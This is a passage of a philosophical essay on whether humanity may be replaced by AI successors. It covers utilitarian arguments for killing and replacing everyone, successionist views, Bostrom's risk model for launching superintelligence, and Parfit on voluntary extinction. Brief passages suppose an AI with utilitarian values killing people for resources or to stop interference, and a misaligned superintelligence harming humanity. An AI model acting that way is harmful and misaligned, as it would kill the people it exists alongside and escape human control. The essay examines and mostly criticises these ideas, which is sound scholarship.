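| Voluntary replacement over a century | (100 × 5.5) + (900 × 6) = 5,950 | 47.6 trillion |
| Kill everyone, successors ready after 5 years | 995 × 6 = 5,970 | 47.76 trillion |

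Total welfare is more than 7 trillion units higher if everyone is killed and replaced than if humans are left alone. A person with forty years left to live loses 200 units, but a successor takes her place after ten years, so only the ten empty years reduce the total. Killing everyone would still produce the higher total if the successors had 5.06 units a year instead of our 5, a little over 1% more.

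Under utilitarianism, whether it is right to kill eight billion people depends on how long the successors take to build. If they take ten years, the voluntary route has the highest total and a utilitarian can say that nobody should die, but killing everyone is best if they take only five.

In Knutsson's other case, "Suboptimal Paradise", the world has become a paradise where nobody suffers. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total, and total utilitarianism again implies that this would be right. A utilitarian can't soften the conclusion here by pointing out how badly many people's lives go now.

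### What utilitarians can say

Utilitarians have long faced smaller cases of the same type, such as the doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. Knutsson asks whether three replies from that debate still work when everyone is killed.

Some utilitarians would accept the implication. If our only duty is to maximize total happiness, a world with less happiness than we could have produced is a worse outcome, whether or not anyone had to die for a better one. Knutsson answers that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder someone, or when a vet puts down a badly injured animal. Producing extra happiness doesn't seem enough to warrant killing. The utilitarian can reply that going without the happiness is worse than the killing. But if we leave humans alone in the example above,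 nobody is deprived of the missing 7 trillion units of happiness, because the beings who would have enjoyed them never exist, whereas replacing humans would kill eight billion people who do. Accepting the implication is consistent, but it makes the theory much harder to believe.

Another reply is that killing everyone would almost never produce the best outcome in practice. Other people would resist, and a person with unusual values usually achieves more by compromising with others than by fighting them. Someone who planned to use AI to kill everyone would have to be confident that it would do what she wanted. A mistake might prevent enormous happiness or create enormous suffering, so Knutsson thinks a careful and peaceful approach would plausibly be best. He also reports a more speculative argument from decision theory. A very large universe may contain many beings who reason as we do, and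 if we choose to kill everyone who stands in the way of our values, we have reason to expect that some of them will destroy things we value for the sake of theirs.

All these considerations depend on circumstances, however. A dictator who already controlled the world would have less need to compromise. Knutsson notes that an AI system with roughly utilitarian values might have practical reasons to kill people. It could use their bodies as raw material, take the resources they live on, or stop them from interfering with its plans. If an agent were confident enough that such a system would create a great deal of happiness, the theory might recommend switching it on, even if it would kill existing people.

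The last reply is indirect utilitarianism, which the British philosopher R. M. Hare developed. It holds that we usually do more good by training ourselves to follow rules such as "do not kill" than by calculating. A person with a good moral character would then never kill everyone, even when doing so would maximise well-being. Knutsson makes three objections. First, the theory still implies that the act would be right, even if no decent person would do it. Second, the best character might differ from person to person, and it might be optimal for at least one president or dictator to be willing to kill in special circumstances. Third, if we should ever calculate, we should surely do so when making a choice about the entire future.

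### What would rule it out

Other moral theories forbid the killing more directly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this account, a larger total can't outweigh an existing person's right not to be killed, because that right isn't part of the total. Many people who believe in rights make exceptions for emergencies and would permit killing one innocent person to save a million. But in Suboptimal Paradise, nobody will suffer or die early if the killer does nothing, so even a theory that allows such exceptions could easily condemn what he does.

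A right not to be killed does not rule out the peaceful replacement Shiller wants. If every couple on Earth freely chose to have only artificial children, humans would die out without anyone violating that right.

A person-affecting view also condemns the killing in Suboptimal Earth. If each of the eight billion people has forty years left, together they lose 1.6 trillion units and gain nothing. The successors' happiness doesn't count, because they would not exist if the killer left everyone alone. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this idea in the 1970s when he said that morality favours making people happy and is neutral about making happy people.

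But this protection weakens once the successors exist. Suppose a foreign government has already built eight billion of them and they need land. Their interests now count too, and if they would gain more from the land than humans would lose by dying, a simple person-affecting calculation could favour killing the humans. This would be especially likely if the successors were super-beneficiaries, beings who turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. The same calculation could favour killing a small minority who refused to convert if everybody else would benefit enough. A right not to be killed covers both cases. So existing people have reason to rely on rights if they want protection from successors as well as from the people who plan to create them.

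### Singer on who can be replaced

Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, tried to show that utilitarians need not treat people as replaceable. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he considered a farmer who painlessly kills a happy animal and breeds another that will be just as happy. If only total happiness matters, the farmer has done nothing wrong. Singer was prepared to accept this for animals that have no sense of themselves as existing over time, provided that they live pleasantly and their deaths cause no distress to others.

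Singer denied that self-aware beings with desires about their own future are replaceable. At the time he was a preference utilitarian, who judged acts by how far they satisfied preferences. If somebody kills a woman who wants to finish her book and see her son grow up, she can do neither, and a new person's happiness doesn't satisfy either wish. On this account, the replacement in Suboptimal Earth is wrong in the case of nearly every human adult. Newborn babies have no such wishes, and Singer's willingness to treat some of them as replaceable has been among the most controversial parts of his work.

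The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh somebody's desire to live, then new preferences created to take its place could outweigh it too. Eight billion successors would have many desires about their futures, perhaps stronger than ours.

In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), Singer considered treating an unsatisfied preference as something like a debt. Satisfying the preference cancels the debt, but creating a new preference and then satisfying it gains nothing. On this view, a successor's satisfied preferences could never make up for the thwarted preferences of the person she replaced. Singer recognised that the view goes too far. Every life leaves some preferences unsatisfied, so it would seem to be wrong to have even a very happy child.

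Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend the view that pleasure and the absence of pain are all that ultimately matter. On this view, a self-aware person's plans have no special weight in themselves, so Singer has to rely much more on the practical replies that Knutsson examines. His changes of mind suggest how hard it is for a utilitarian to treat a particular person as irreplaceable.

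### What present advocates offer the living

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) defines successionists as people who regard artificial intelligence as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans then went extinct. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of such views, quotes this definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) and complains that the label draws attention away from a larger group who reject AI successors but want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Their plan at least offers something to existing people who want to convert, while advocates of separate successors have to explain what existing people would get, or why they should accept getting nothing.

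In a passage from a 2016 newspaper article, translated by Knutsson, the Swedish utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö starts from ordinary death. He writes that it is good that the old step down for new generations who see the world with fresh eyes. He then imagines beings who are wiser and more peaceful than humans, with a greater appetite for life, and asks, "Why would 'we' then not step down in favour of them?" He expects genetically improved people to come first and artificial intelligences later, and he invites his readers to rejoice with those who will one day take our place.

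Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö supports killing people in order to replace them, and suggests he may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind. But it isn't clear why Tännsjö's view would require the change to be peaceful, since according to Knutsson he believes that a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient to save five others if there would be no bad side effects. The benefits of ordinary death don't justify killing people to replace them, because an old man can be glad that younger people will succeed him without giving anyone permission to hasten his death.

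Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research company Emerj, popularised the phrase "worthy successor". He uses it for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His interview series on how to define and create such a successor includes *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, with the British cosmologist Martin Rees. Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. By Faggella's account, Rees would not regard the loss of our species as the true tragedy.

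Faggella does not welcome every succession. He and the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed scenarios to avoid as well as the traits that would make a successor worthy. But a successor's worthiness doesn't settle how it should treat the people it succeeds. A being with magnificent experiences and a superb mind might still take over by starving people. If worthiness includes treating humans decently, then whether a successor is worthy depends partly on what decent treatment requires. The definition also leaves unclear who "we" are, since many people would not gladly prefer any such successor. Vox describes an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor where Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, protested that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.

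Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has said more than Faggella or Tännsjö about the position of existing people. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

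Even if all four claims are true, they don't show that anyone may hasten the change or treat people badly during it. Everyone's death is inevitable too, but murder is still wrong. Sutton accepts that some successions would be bad, but he encourages people to think positively about the prospect. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends that we embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a report from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, adds a reason based on the successors' interests. Sutton thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people should not resist their rise.

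Patel objected that calling successors our offspring would not be enough to reassure him, since the Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who controls states or atom bombs anyway, and that we should avoid "entitlement", the idea that because we were here first, things should always go well for us. That is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to dictate how the universe will look in a million years, but a poor one to someone who wants to keep her house. Sutton seems to recognise the difference, since he told Patel that it is more appropriate for us to control our own lives, goals and families than the distant future.

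He was less reassuring when a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reproduces part of the resulting essay from October 2025, quotes him as replying, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He may be right, but a person can object to being killed by machines without believing that human DNA is sacred. Being alive and wanting to stay alive is reason enough to object, and a machine with no DNA could object for the same reason if humans were about to destroy it.

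In the interview with Patel, Sutton said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. If he means it as a firm condition, he and Shiller agree that nobody may force a replacement on existing people. The condition is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If successors will gain most of the world's resources and power whether or not humans consent, people can choose at most how they personally respond, such as by converting, working alongside the successors or keeping out of their way. A farmer who wanted to do none of these things could not refuse the change as a whole, and whether his choice was voluntary would depend on how well he could live after saying no.

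## How much risk may a transition impose on people alive today?

A transition to a world of superior minds could kill everyone alive today, even if nobody meant any harm. But without new medicine, existing people will all die anyway, and very advanced AI might supply that medicine. Their interests can therefore count in favour of a dangerous transition as well as against it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for existing people. The term, which he defines only loosely, usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He supposes that it could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody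 builds it. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which other writers have compared it. A patient with severe heart disease might die during the operation, but she will probably die within months without it.

If a launch failed and the machines carried on without us, that would be a violent replacement. A successful launch need not replace anybody, since humans might live alongside the AI for centuries, though they could still lose work and power to it.

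### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

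Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. The average person can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years from a launch and 40 years without one, so a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%.

The general formula allows for other death rates and for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

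The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the death rate never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400 in the example. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Not launching is worth q₀/m₀ to the average person, a launch is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, and the formula gives the risk x at which the two are equal.

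If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life makes a much bigger difference. If the AI failed to stop ageing and success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one third. So someone who expects superintelligence to bring better cancer drugs but no cure for ageing should refuse a 40% risk, even if they care only about themselves.

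### Waiting for a safer launch

Besides launching now or never launching, people could wait while researchers make the system safer, though some would die in the meantime. Bostrom models this by assuming that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. The table applies his formulas to a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if it happened today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if all years of life count equally | Best wait if people discount the future by 3% a year | Best wait with the same discounting, if life after the launch is twice as good |
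|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

If all years of life count equally and safety improves very slowly, it is best to launch at once, because people would die waiting for almost no extra safety. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is best, since the risk soon becomes small. The longest waits are justified when the rate of improvement is between these extremes. Even on the best date, the risk can still be extremely high. If the risk falls by 5% a year, the best launch date under the formula is after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. After that, existing people would lose more years of life to ordinary deaths than they would gain from the extra safety.

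Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further away it is. It usually favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of living for centuries much more than it reduces the loss from dying next year. The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date. If that life would be good enough, discounting itself becomes a reason to launch sooner, because people who discount the future want the better life soon.

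People may also value extra years less the more years they already have. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin flip that either doubled our remaining lifespan or killed us. His preferred estimate, from studies in health economics, implies that a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. This lowers the simple threshold from 97% to 93%. In the timing model, it makes the best waiting times longer but doesn't change the general pattern.

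He also expects safety work to progress fastest just after a sufficiently powerful system exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. In many versions of his model, the best strategy is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests would help to decide how long the pause should be, although the tests he imagines could seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

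Ordinary medical progress could justify waiting much longer to launch superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of us could expect to be alive to benefit. Readers who discussed the paper with him online complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is. The omission is serious because much of the case for hurrying depends on existing people having no safer way to avoid dying of old age.

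### The old and the young

Bostrom calculates risk limits only for the average person, who has 40 years left, but the same inequality gives a limit for each age. If a person has L years left and success would add 20 years, she gains from any launch with a risk below 20 / (L + 20). This limit is lower for people with more years left, so the interests of existing people can conflict.

| Years left without a launch | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years | Highest acceptable risk if success gives everyone 1,400 years |
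|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 70 | 22% | 95.0% |

Suppose a launch carries a 50% risk of death but would add 20 years to each person's life if it worked. A woman with 5 years left would raise her expected remaining life to 12.5 years. Her great-granddaughter, who has 70 years left, would see hers fall to 45. Even if they agree about every fact, the woman has good selfish reasons to want the launch and the girl has good selfish reasons to fear it.

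If success meant 1,400 years of life, both would prefer an immediate launch at 50% risk to no launch ever, but they would still disagree about the date. If the risk falls by 5% a year, the best date under the formula is today for the woman and about 17 years from now for the girl. By then, about 97% of the people who had a life expectancy of 5 years would be dead. A real child would want to wait even longer, because the formula assumes that she is as likely to die at ten as at eighty.

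Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Poor and sick people have less to lose, and sick people can't wait for the risk to fall. He argues that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody whose life is worse, would also bring the launch date forward.

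This argument depends on who counts as badly off. An 85-year-old has little time left, but she has already had far more life than a child. Bostrom doesn't think that past years in themselves weaken her claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a better claim because he has lived less so far. Bostrom finds it more plausible to judge how badly off people are by the total length of their lives.

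Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is complete after about seventy years. On that view, the launch should happen much later, because the old would have little to gain from it and the young could lose years they need for a complete life. He replies that extra years seem worth little in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might end. Even now, many old people care about living longer. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

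This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that old people have no strong interest in further life, but it is less convincing as a reason to launch early. The therapy in Bostrom's example endangers nobody, while a launch would risk a child's remaining seventy years to help somebody else. If the launch failed, the children it killed would have had some of the shortest lives of all. A prioritarian who judges people by how their lives actually turn out, rather than by their prospects beforehand, might well therefore favour caution.

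### Surgery without the patient's consent

A surgeon may not operate on a competent woman who refuses, even if the operation would double her life expectancy. If she agrees and dies, she has risked only her own life. Launching a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people at once, including many who had refused and infants who could not answer. With a risky rejuvenation drug that endangered only the people who took it, the old could take it now and the young could wait for a safer version. Much of the conflict between old and young over a launch exists because nobody can launch a superintelligence for the old alone.

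*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) compares releasing a powerful new AI model to a gamble in a taxi. A passenger is riding with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström notes that a new AI model has much larger potential benefits but also puts many more lives at stake. The driver also asks his passengers before taking the risk, whereas the people put at risk by an AI release are generally not asked.

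But requiring everyone's consent would be far too strict. Häggström reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone affected by a large engineering project has a veto, hardly any such project can go ahead. If they have no veto, they can't opt out, so it is misleading to say they gave informed consent. Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't suit decisions like this, and that AI companies instead need democratic consent from the population at large.

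Most of us let motorists endanger pedestrians without asking them, probably because the risk is small and nearly everyone gains from having cars. A launch might be acceptable for the same reason if every person gained from it on average. If success would add 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would then be 22%, the limit for a child, rather than 33%, the limit for the average person. But if success would add 1,400 years, the same test would permit a 94% risk of killing everyone, which is far greater than the risk from traffic. A gain on average for each person seems too weak a condition when people have not agreed to the risk.

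It is hard to say what risk would be low enough. The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and he put his own at 2%. Häggström gives no number, but he thinks the current risk is far too high and that developers should have to show it is small before they release anything. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one product at a time, because if each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

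Deaths caused by a launch differ morally from deaths during a delay, though one might reply that delay kills people too, so nobody can avoid imposing a risk of death on others. If a launch kills a healthy child, the people responsible have caused her death, whereas if an old man dies of heart failure before AI can cure him, the people who waited have at most failed to save him. One supporter of faster development rejected this distinction in the online discussion. He thought that a government that forcibly delays medical progress harms people in the same way as somebody who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. Another reader answered that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure doesn't harm the patients it would have saved.

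The gunman surely does wrong, but his case differs from a ban on superintelligence because the operation he prevents would endanger only the patient, while launching a superintelligence could kill everyone else too. A patient has no right to an operation that might kill everyone else in the hospital. Banning AI research that posed no such danger would be much harder to defend, and if the ban delayed cures, sick people would have a strong complaint against it.

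### What a count of life-years leaves out

Bostrom considers only people who exist now and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, which include digital minds with moral status. Even if superintelligent systems could be happy or suffer, their welfare would not enter the calculation, so we can't use the model to weigh the lives of successors against ours.

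He says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, since nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, work might move to secret military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says much less about how a pause could help, so the paper is easy to read as advice to hurry, despite his disclaimer.

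In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes the disclaimer, calling the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions he chose to work out and publish. He also objects that the model counts almost nothing except the length and quality of people's own lives, when most people care about other things too. Häggström expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking in order to live to 1,000, would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95% or 1%. He thinks it would be paternalistic to overrule such a person for the sake of her own life expectancy. He further objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and would ask for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

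Häggström gives no survey evidence for his guess about the average person. One reader of his essay said he would accept a 1% risk and seriously consider 20%, so opinions may vary more than Häggström supposes. If people disagree this much about the risk, that is a reason to ask them before taking it.

Bostrom has answered some of these criticisms in online discussion. He agreed that a patient would presumably make the final decision about her own surgery, but said that an analysis of the options can still inform a decision, whoever ought to make it. He also said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories have votes. He thinks it is worth finding out what each theory would recommend.

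He accepted that people have preferences the model leaves out, such as wanting their children to be happy. In the paper, he argues that concern for family may not change the best launch date much, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. This argument seems plausible if everyone survives to enjoy the result, but it doesn't address a grandmother who would rather die next year than take a 30% chance that her grandchildren die with her.

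Bostrom's critics have often quoted the 97% figure as the risk he considers acceptable. He called this highly misleading. In the simplest model, a launch increases life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, but that model leaves out many important things, including how the gains and losses are distributed.

Bostrom notes that one could also define the risk as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The simple calculation then gives the same result for a 96% chance that everyone dies and for a launch that is certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. One commenter used this equivalence to show how much the model ignores. Nearly everybody would find the certain killing of 96% monstrous, yet the commenter argued that the gamble with everyone's lives is worse in one respect, because survivors of the other launch could have children and carry on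 human life.

Bostrom answered that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if both lead to the same number of deaths. He added that a lottery with a few survivors would leave people with radically unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to even if everyone had the same chance. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model doesn't contain. If the difference between killing and allowing deaths matters here, or how lives turn out, it is hard to justify ignoring these considerations in the decision to launch.

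The simple threshold also treats instant death as the worst possible outcome. Some readers pointed out that a powerful AI, or the people who controlled it, might keep humans alive in permanent servitude. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, existing people might then gain on average from a launch even if misalignment were certain, but only if the survivors had long lives worth living. A system that could rejuvenate people could also keep them alive in misery.

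### If future generations count

In the year 1300, Bostrom's calculation could have favored a disturbing gamble. Suppose the average person then had 25 years left, and an alchemist offered a potion with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years. Drinking it would have raised average remaining life expectancy from 25 years to 140, but it would probably have ended humanity seven centuries ago. One of Bostrom's critics made a similar point about earlier generations in general, and most of us are glad that none of them could take such a gamble.

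Bostrom's own earlier work gives a reason to refuse the potion. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay wastes a vast amount of possible happiness. It concludes that standard utilitarians should still care far more about safety than speed, because we would lose only a few years of a very long future through delay but all of it through extinction. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, for example, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay.

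Everyone now alive would die in the first century or so of that delay. An impersonal view could therefore justify protecting existing people from a reckless launch, but also justify letting them all die of old age for a slight improvement in safety. Even that protection is unreliable, because a total utilitarian who expected the machines to be much happier than humans would have no reason to consider our extinction a waste, and might be as willing to take the risk as a utilitarian would be to kill everyone in Suboptimal Earth. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom said that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of his conclusion.

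According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medical decisions or even war comes from *Astronomical Waste*. Opponents often object that if we give full weight to trillions of possible people, the billions who exist count for almost nothing. This is a strong objection to sacrificing the living without limit, but we can give future people some weight without giving them nearly all of it.

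Even a little concern for later generations can considerably delay the best launch date. In the earlier example, launching carries a 50% risk of extinction that falls by 5% a year. If existing people care only about their own lifespans, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after 8.8 years, when their life expectancy is 774 years and the risk is 32%. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of people not yet born, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to about 16%.

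## Is anyone wronged if humanity dwindles gradually and by choice?

Humanity could also end without anybody dying early or taking a risk. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) supposes that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life. When the last of these people die, human history ends. Parfit asks whether this would be bad, and whether they would have acted wrongly.

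If everyone alive chooses to let humanity dwindle, it is hard to find anyone they have hurt. They all got what they chose, and the people who might have lived after them never exist and so miss nothing. This case has no successor population, but it raises the main difficulty about voluntary dwindling, which is finding anyone who is wronged.

### The No Complainants Claim

Parfit uses the name "No Complainants Claim" for the principle that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone it has wronged. The act need not have made that person worse off, since we can wrong people without doing that, and Parfit thinks some of the clearest examples involve the dead.

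He grants that the claim has moral force. It fits well with contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose that people can reasonably reject a principle only if it would be in some way worse for them. Then nobody can reject a principle that lets everyone stay childless by objecting that it prevents future lives, because people who never exist can't be worse off.

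Parfit still believed that ending history in this way would be wrong. His argument starts with an imagined person, Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be worse if Sam existed, because his life would be bad for him. His life would be bad for him even though never existing would not have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam. If it can be bad for someone to be brought into existence, Parfit argues, it can also be good for someone, which he calls an existential benefit. He then proposes that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, even if the two outcomes contain different people.

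Suppose that eight billion people choose the thousand-year lives, and that humanity would otherwise have stayed at eight billion. For the first thousand years, both histories contain the same number of people at any moment. After that, the long-lived people are gone, whereas the ordinary population would still have numbered eight billion. Da Silva (2015) argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that large enough gains to the living could make up for the loss. If humanity would otherwise have lasted 1,500 years, each year of the long lives would need to be 1.5 times as good as an ordinary year. If humanity would have lasted a million years, each would need to be a thousand times as good.

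This supports Parfit's view that the outcome would be worse, but not his view that anyone would act wrongly. Elsewhere in the article, he says it is wrong to make things go much worse if an alternative would be worse for no one and would have no other moral flaw. That rule does not cover the thousand-year case, because anyone who turned down the long life would lose about nine centuries. Like Shiller, Parfit needs a further principle about how much people must give up for the sake of later lives. In ordinary dwindling, the sacrifice would vary, since a couple who would enjoy a second child would lose little by having one, but a woman who has never wanted children would lose a great deal.

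Parfit's direct answer to the No Complainants Claim is that morality involves more than avoiding complaints, since we could avoid them all by doing nothing. If we create people with good lives, we give them reasons to be grateful, and he thinks the difference between causing gratitude and avoiding regret is only one of degree. He promised to return to the claim but died early on 2 January 2017, the day after he submitted the unfinished draft.

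Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on Parfit's article to suggest that merely possible people might have a claim to be brought into existence. If so, countless possible people would have a complaint in the thousand-year case. But they would also have one whenever a couple decided to stop at two children, and a claim that almost everyone may almost always ignore seems too weak to make dwindling wrong.

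One could also argue that the complaints count in favor of dwindling. According to *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, an essay on Parfit's population ethics, Parfit came close to arguing that it is always wrong to have children. Every family line may eventually produce someone whose life is not worth living, and perhaps no benefit to the other members can justify creating that person. Few people will accept the second premise, but anyone who does should welcome dwindling, since it is the only form of replacement that reduces human births without force.

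### Reasons to continue that are not claims

In 2017, the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns used contractualism to assess four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilization would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and people would go through psychological trauma. She concluded that only the last two count, because contractualism is concerned with reasons that particular people have on their own behalf. On this account, somebody who secretly put a sterilising drug in the water supply would wrong the people who drank it, but there would be nothing to object to if everybody freely decided against having children and nobody suffered as a result.

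Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on contractualism. Humanity will die out sooner or later, and he thinks the exact timing does not matter from an impersonal point of view. Handfield, in *A good exit*, quotes his argument that human history has no natural span that we could cut short. Today was our species' childhood if we last for countless millennia, and its old age if we disappear tomorrow. Handfield also compares two human populations, one crowded and short-lived, the other sparse and long-lived. Every life in one matches an equally good life in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer the longer history.

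This shows that a longer history is not better merely for being longer. An earlier end may still be a loss, though, because it usually means fewer lives in total. Parfit and Finneron-Burns disagree about whether that matters.

Lenman thinks people have personal reasons to want humanity to continue. He compares learning that extinction is imminent to a couple learning that they cannot have the children they had planned on. People want someone to carry on what they started and to think about them occasionally. These reasons depend on people having such wishes, so they would disappear in a population that had stopped caring about posterity.

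The philosopher Johann Frick replies to views like these that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just because it is useful. He says that what makes humanity special includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. This value gives us a reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, even if nobody would have a complaint if it did not. It does not give us a reason to create as many people as possible, because we can cherish something without wanting more of it.

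Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, raises the difficulty that humans die. We can respect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, but humanity lasts only if people keep having children. She compares it to a forest, which lasts only if somebody keeps planting trees. Frick's reason is therefore a reason to create new people, though it leaves open how many and who should have them. If a forest needs a thousand new trees a year and a million people could plant one each, no particular person does wrong by not planting one.

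In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo rejects the idea that humanity has value in addition to the welfare of future people. But even if Frick is right that it does, the people in Parfit's case would have ignored a good reason without necessarily wronging anybody. A reason to keep humanity going might justify paying couples to have children or teaching the young to value family life, but if one woman declines to have children, it does not follow that she has denied her neighbours something she owed them.

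### The last generations

Dwindling would also affect people born during it. In the earlier example, couples have one human child on average, so each generation is half the size of the last. If a generation lasts 30 years, everyone lives to 90 and the decline is equally fast everywhere, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| Generations from now | Years from now | Humans alive | Humans aged 20 to 40 | Native speakers of English, from about 400 million today |
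|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 250 million | 33 million | 12.5 million |
| 10 | 300 | 7.8 million | 1 million | 390,000 |
| 15 | 450 | 240,000 | 32,000 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 600 | 7,600 | 1,000 | 380 |
| 25 | 750 | 240 | 32 | 12 |
| 30 | 900 | 7 | 1 | None |

The first problem would be caring for the old. Under these assumptions, a steady population has one person over 60 for every person between 30 and 60, and the shrinking one would have two. The ratio would reach that level within the first century and then stop rising, because each generation is in the same position as the one before. A growing successor population could probably supply all the nurses and farm workers the old people needed, though some old people would still prefer human visitors.

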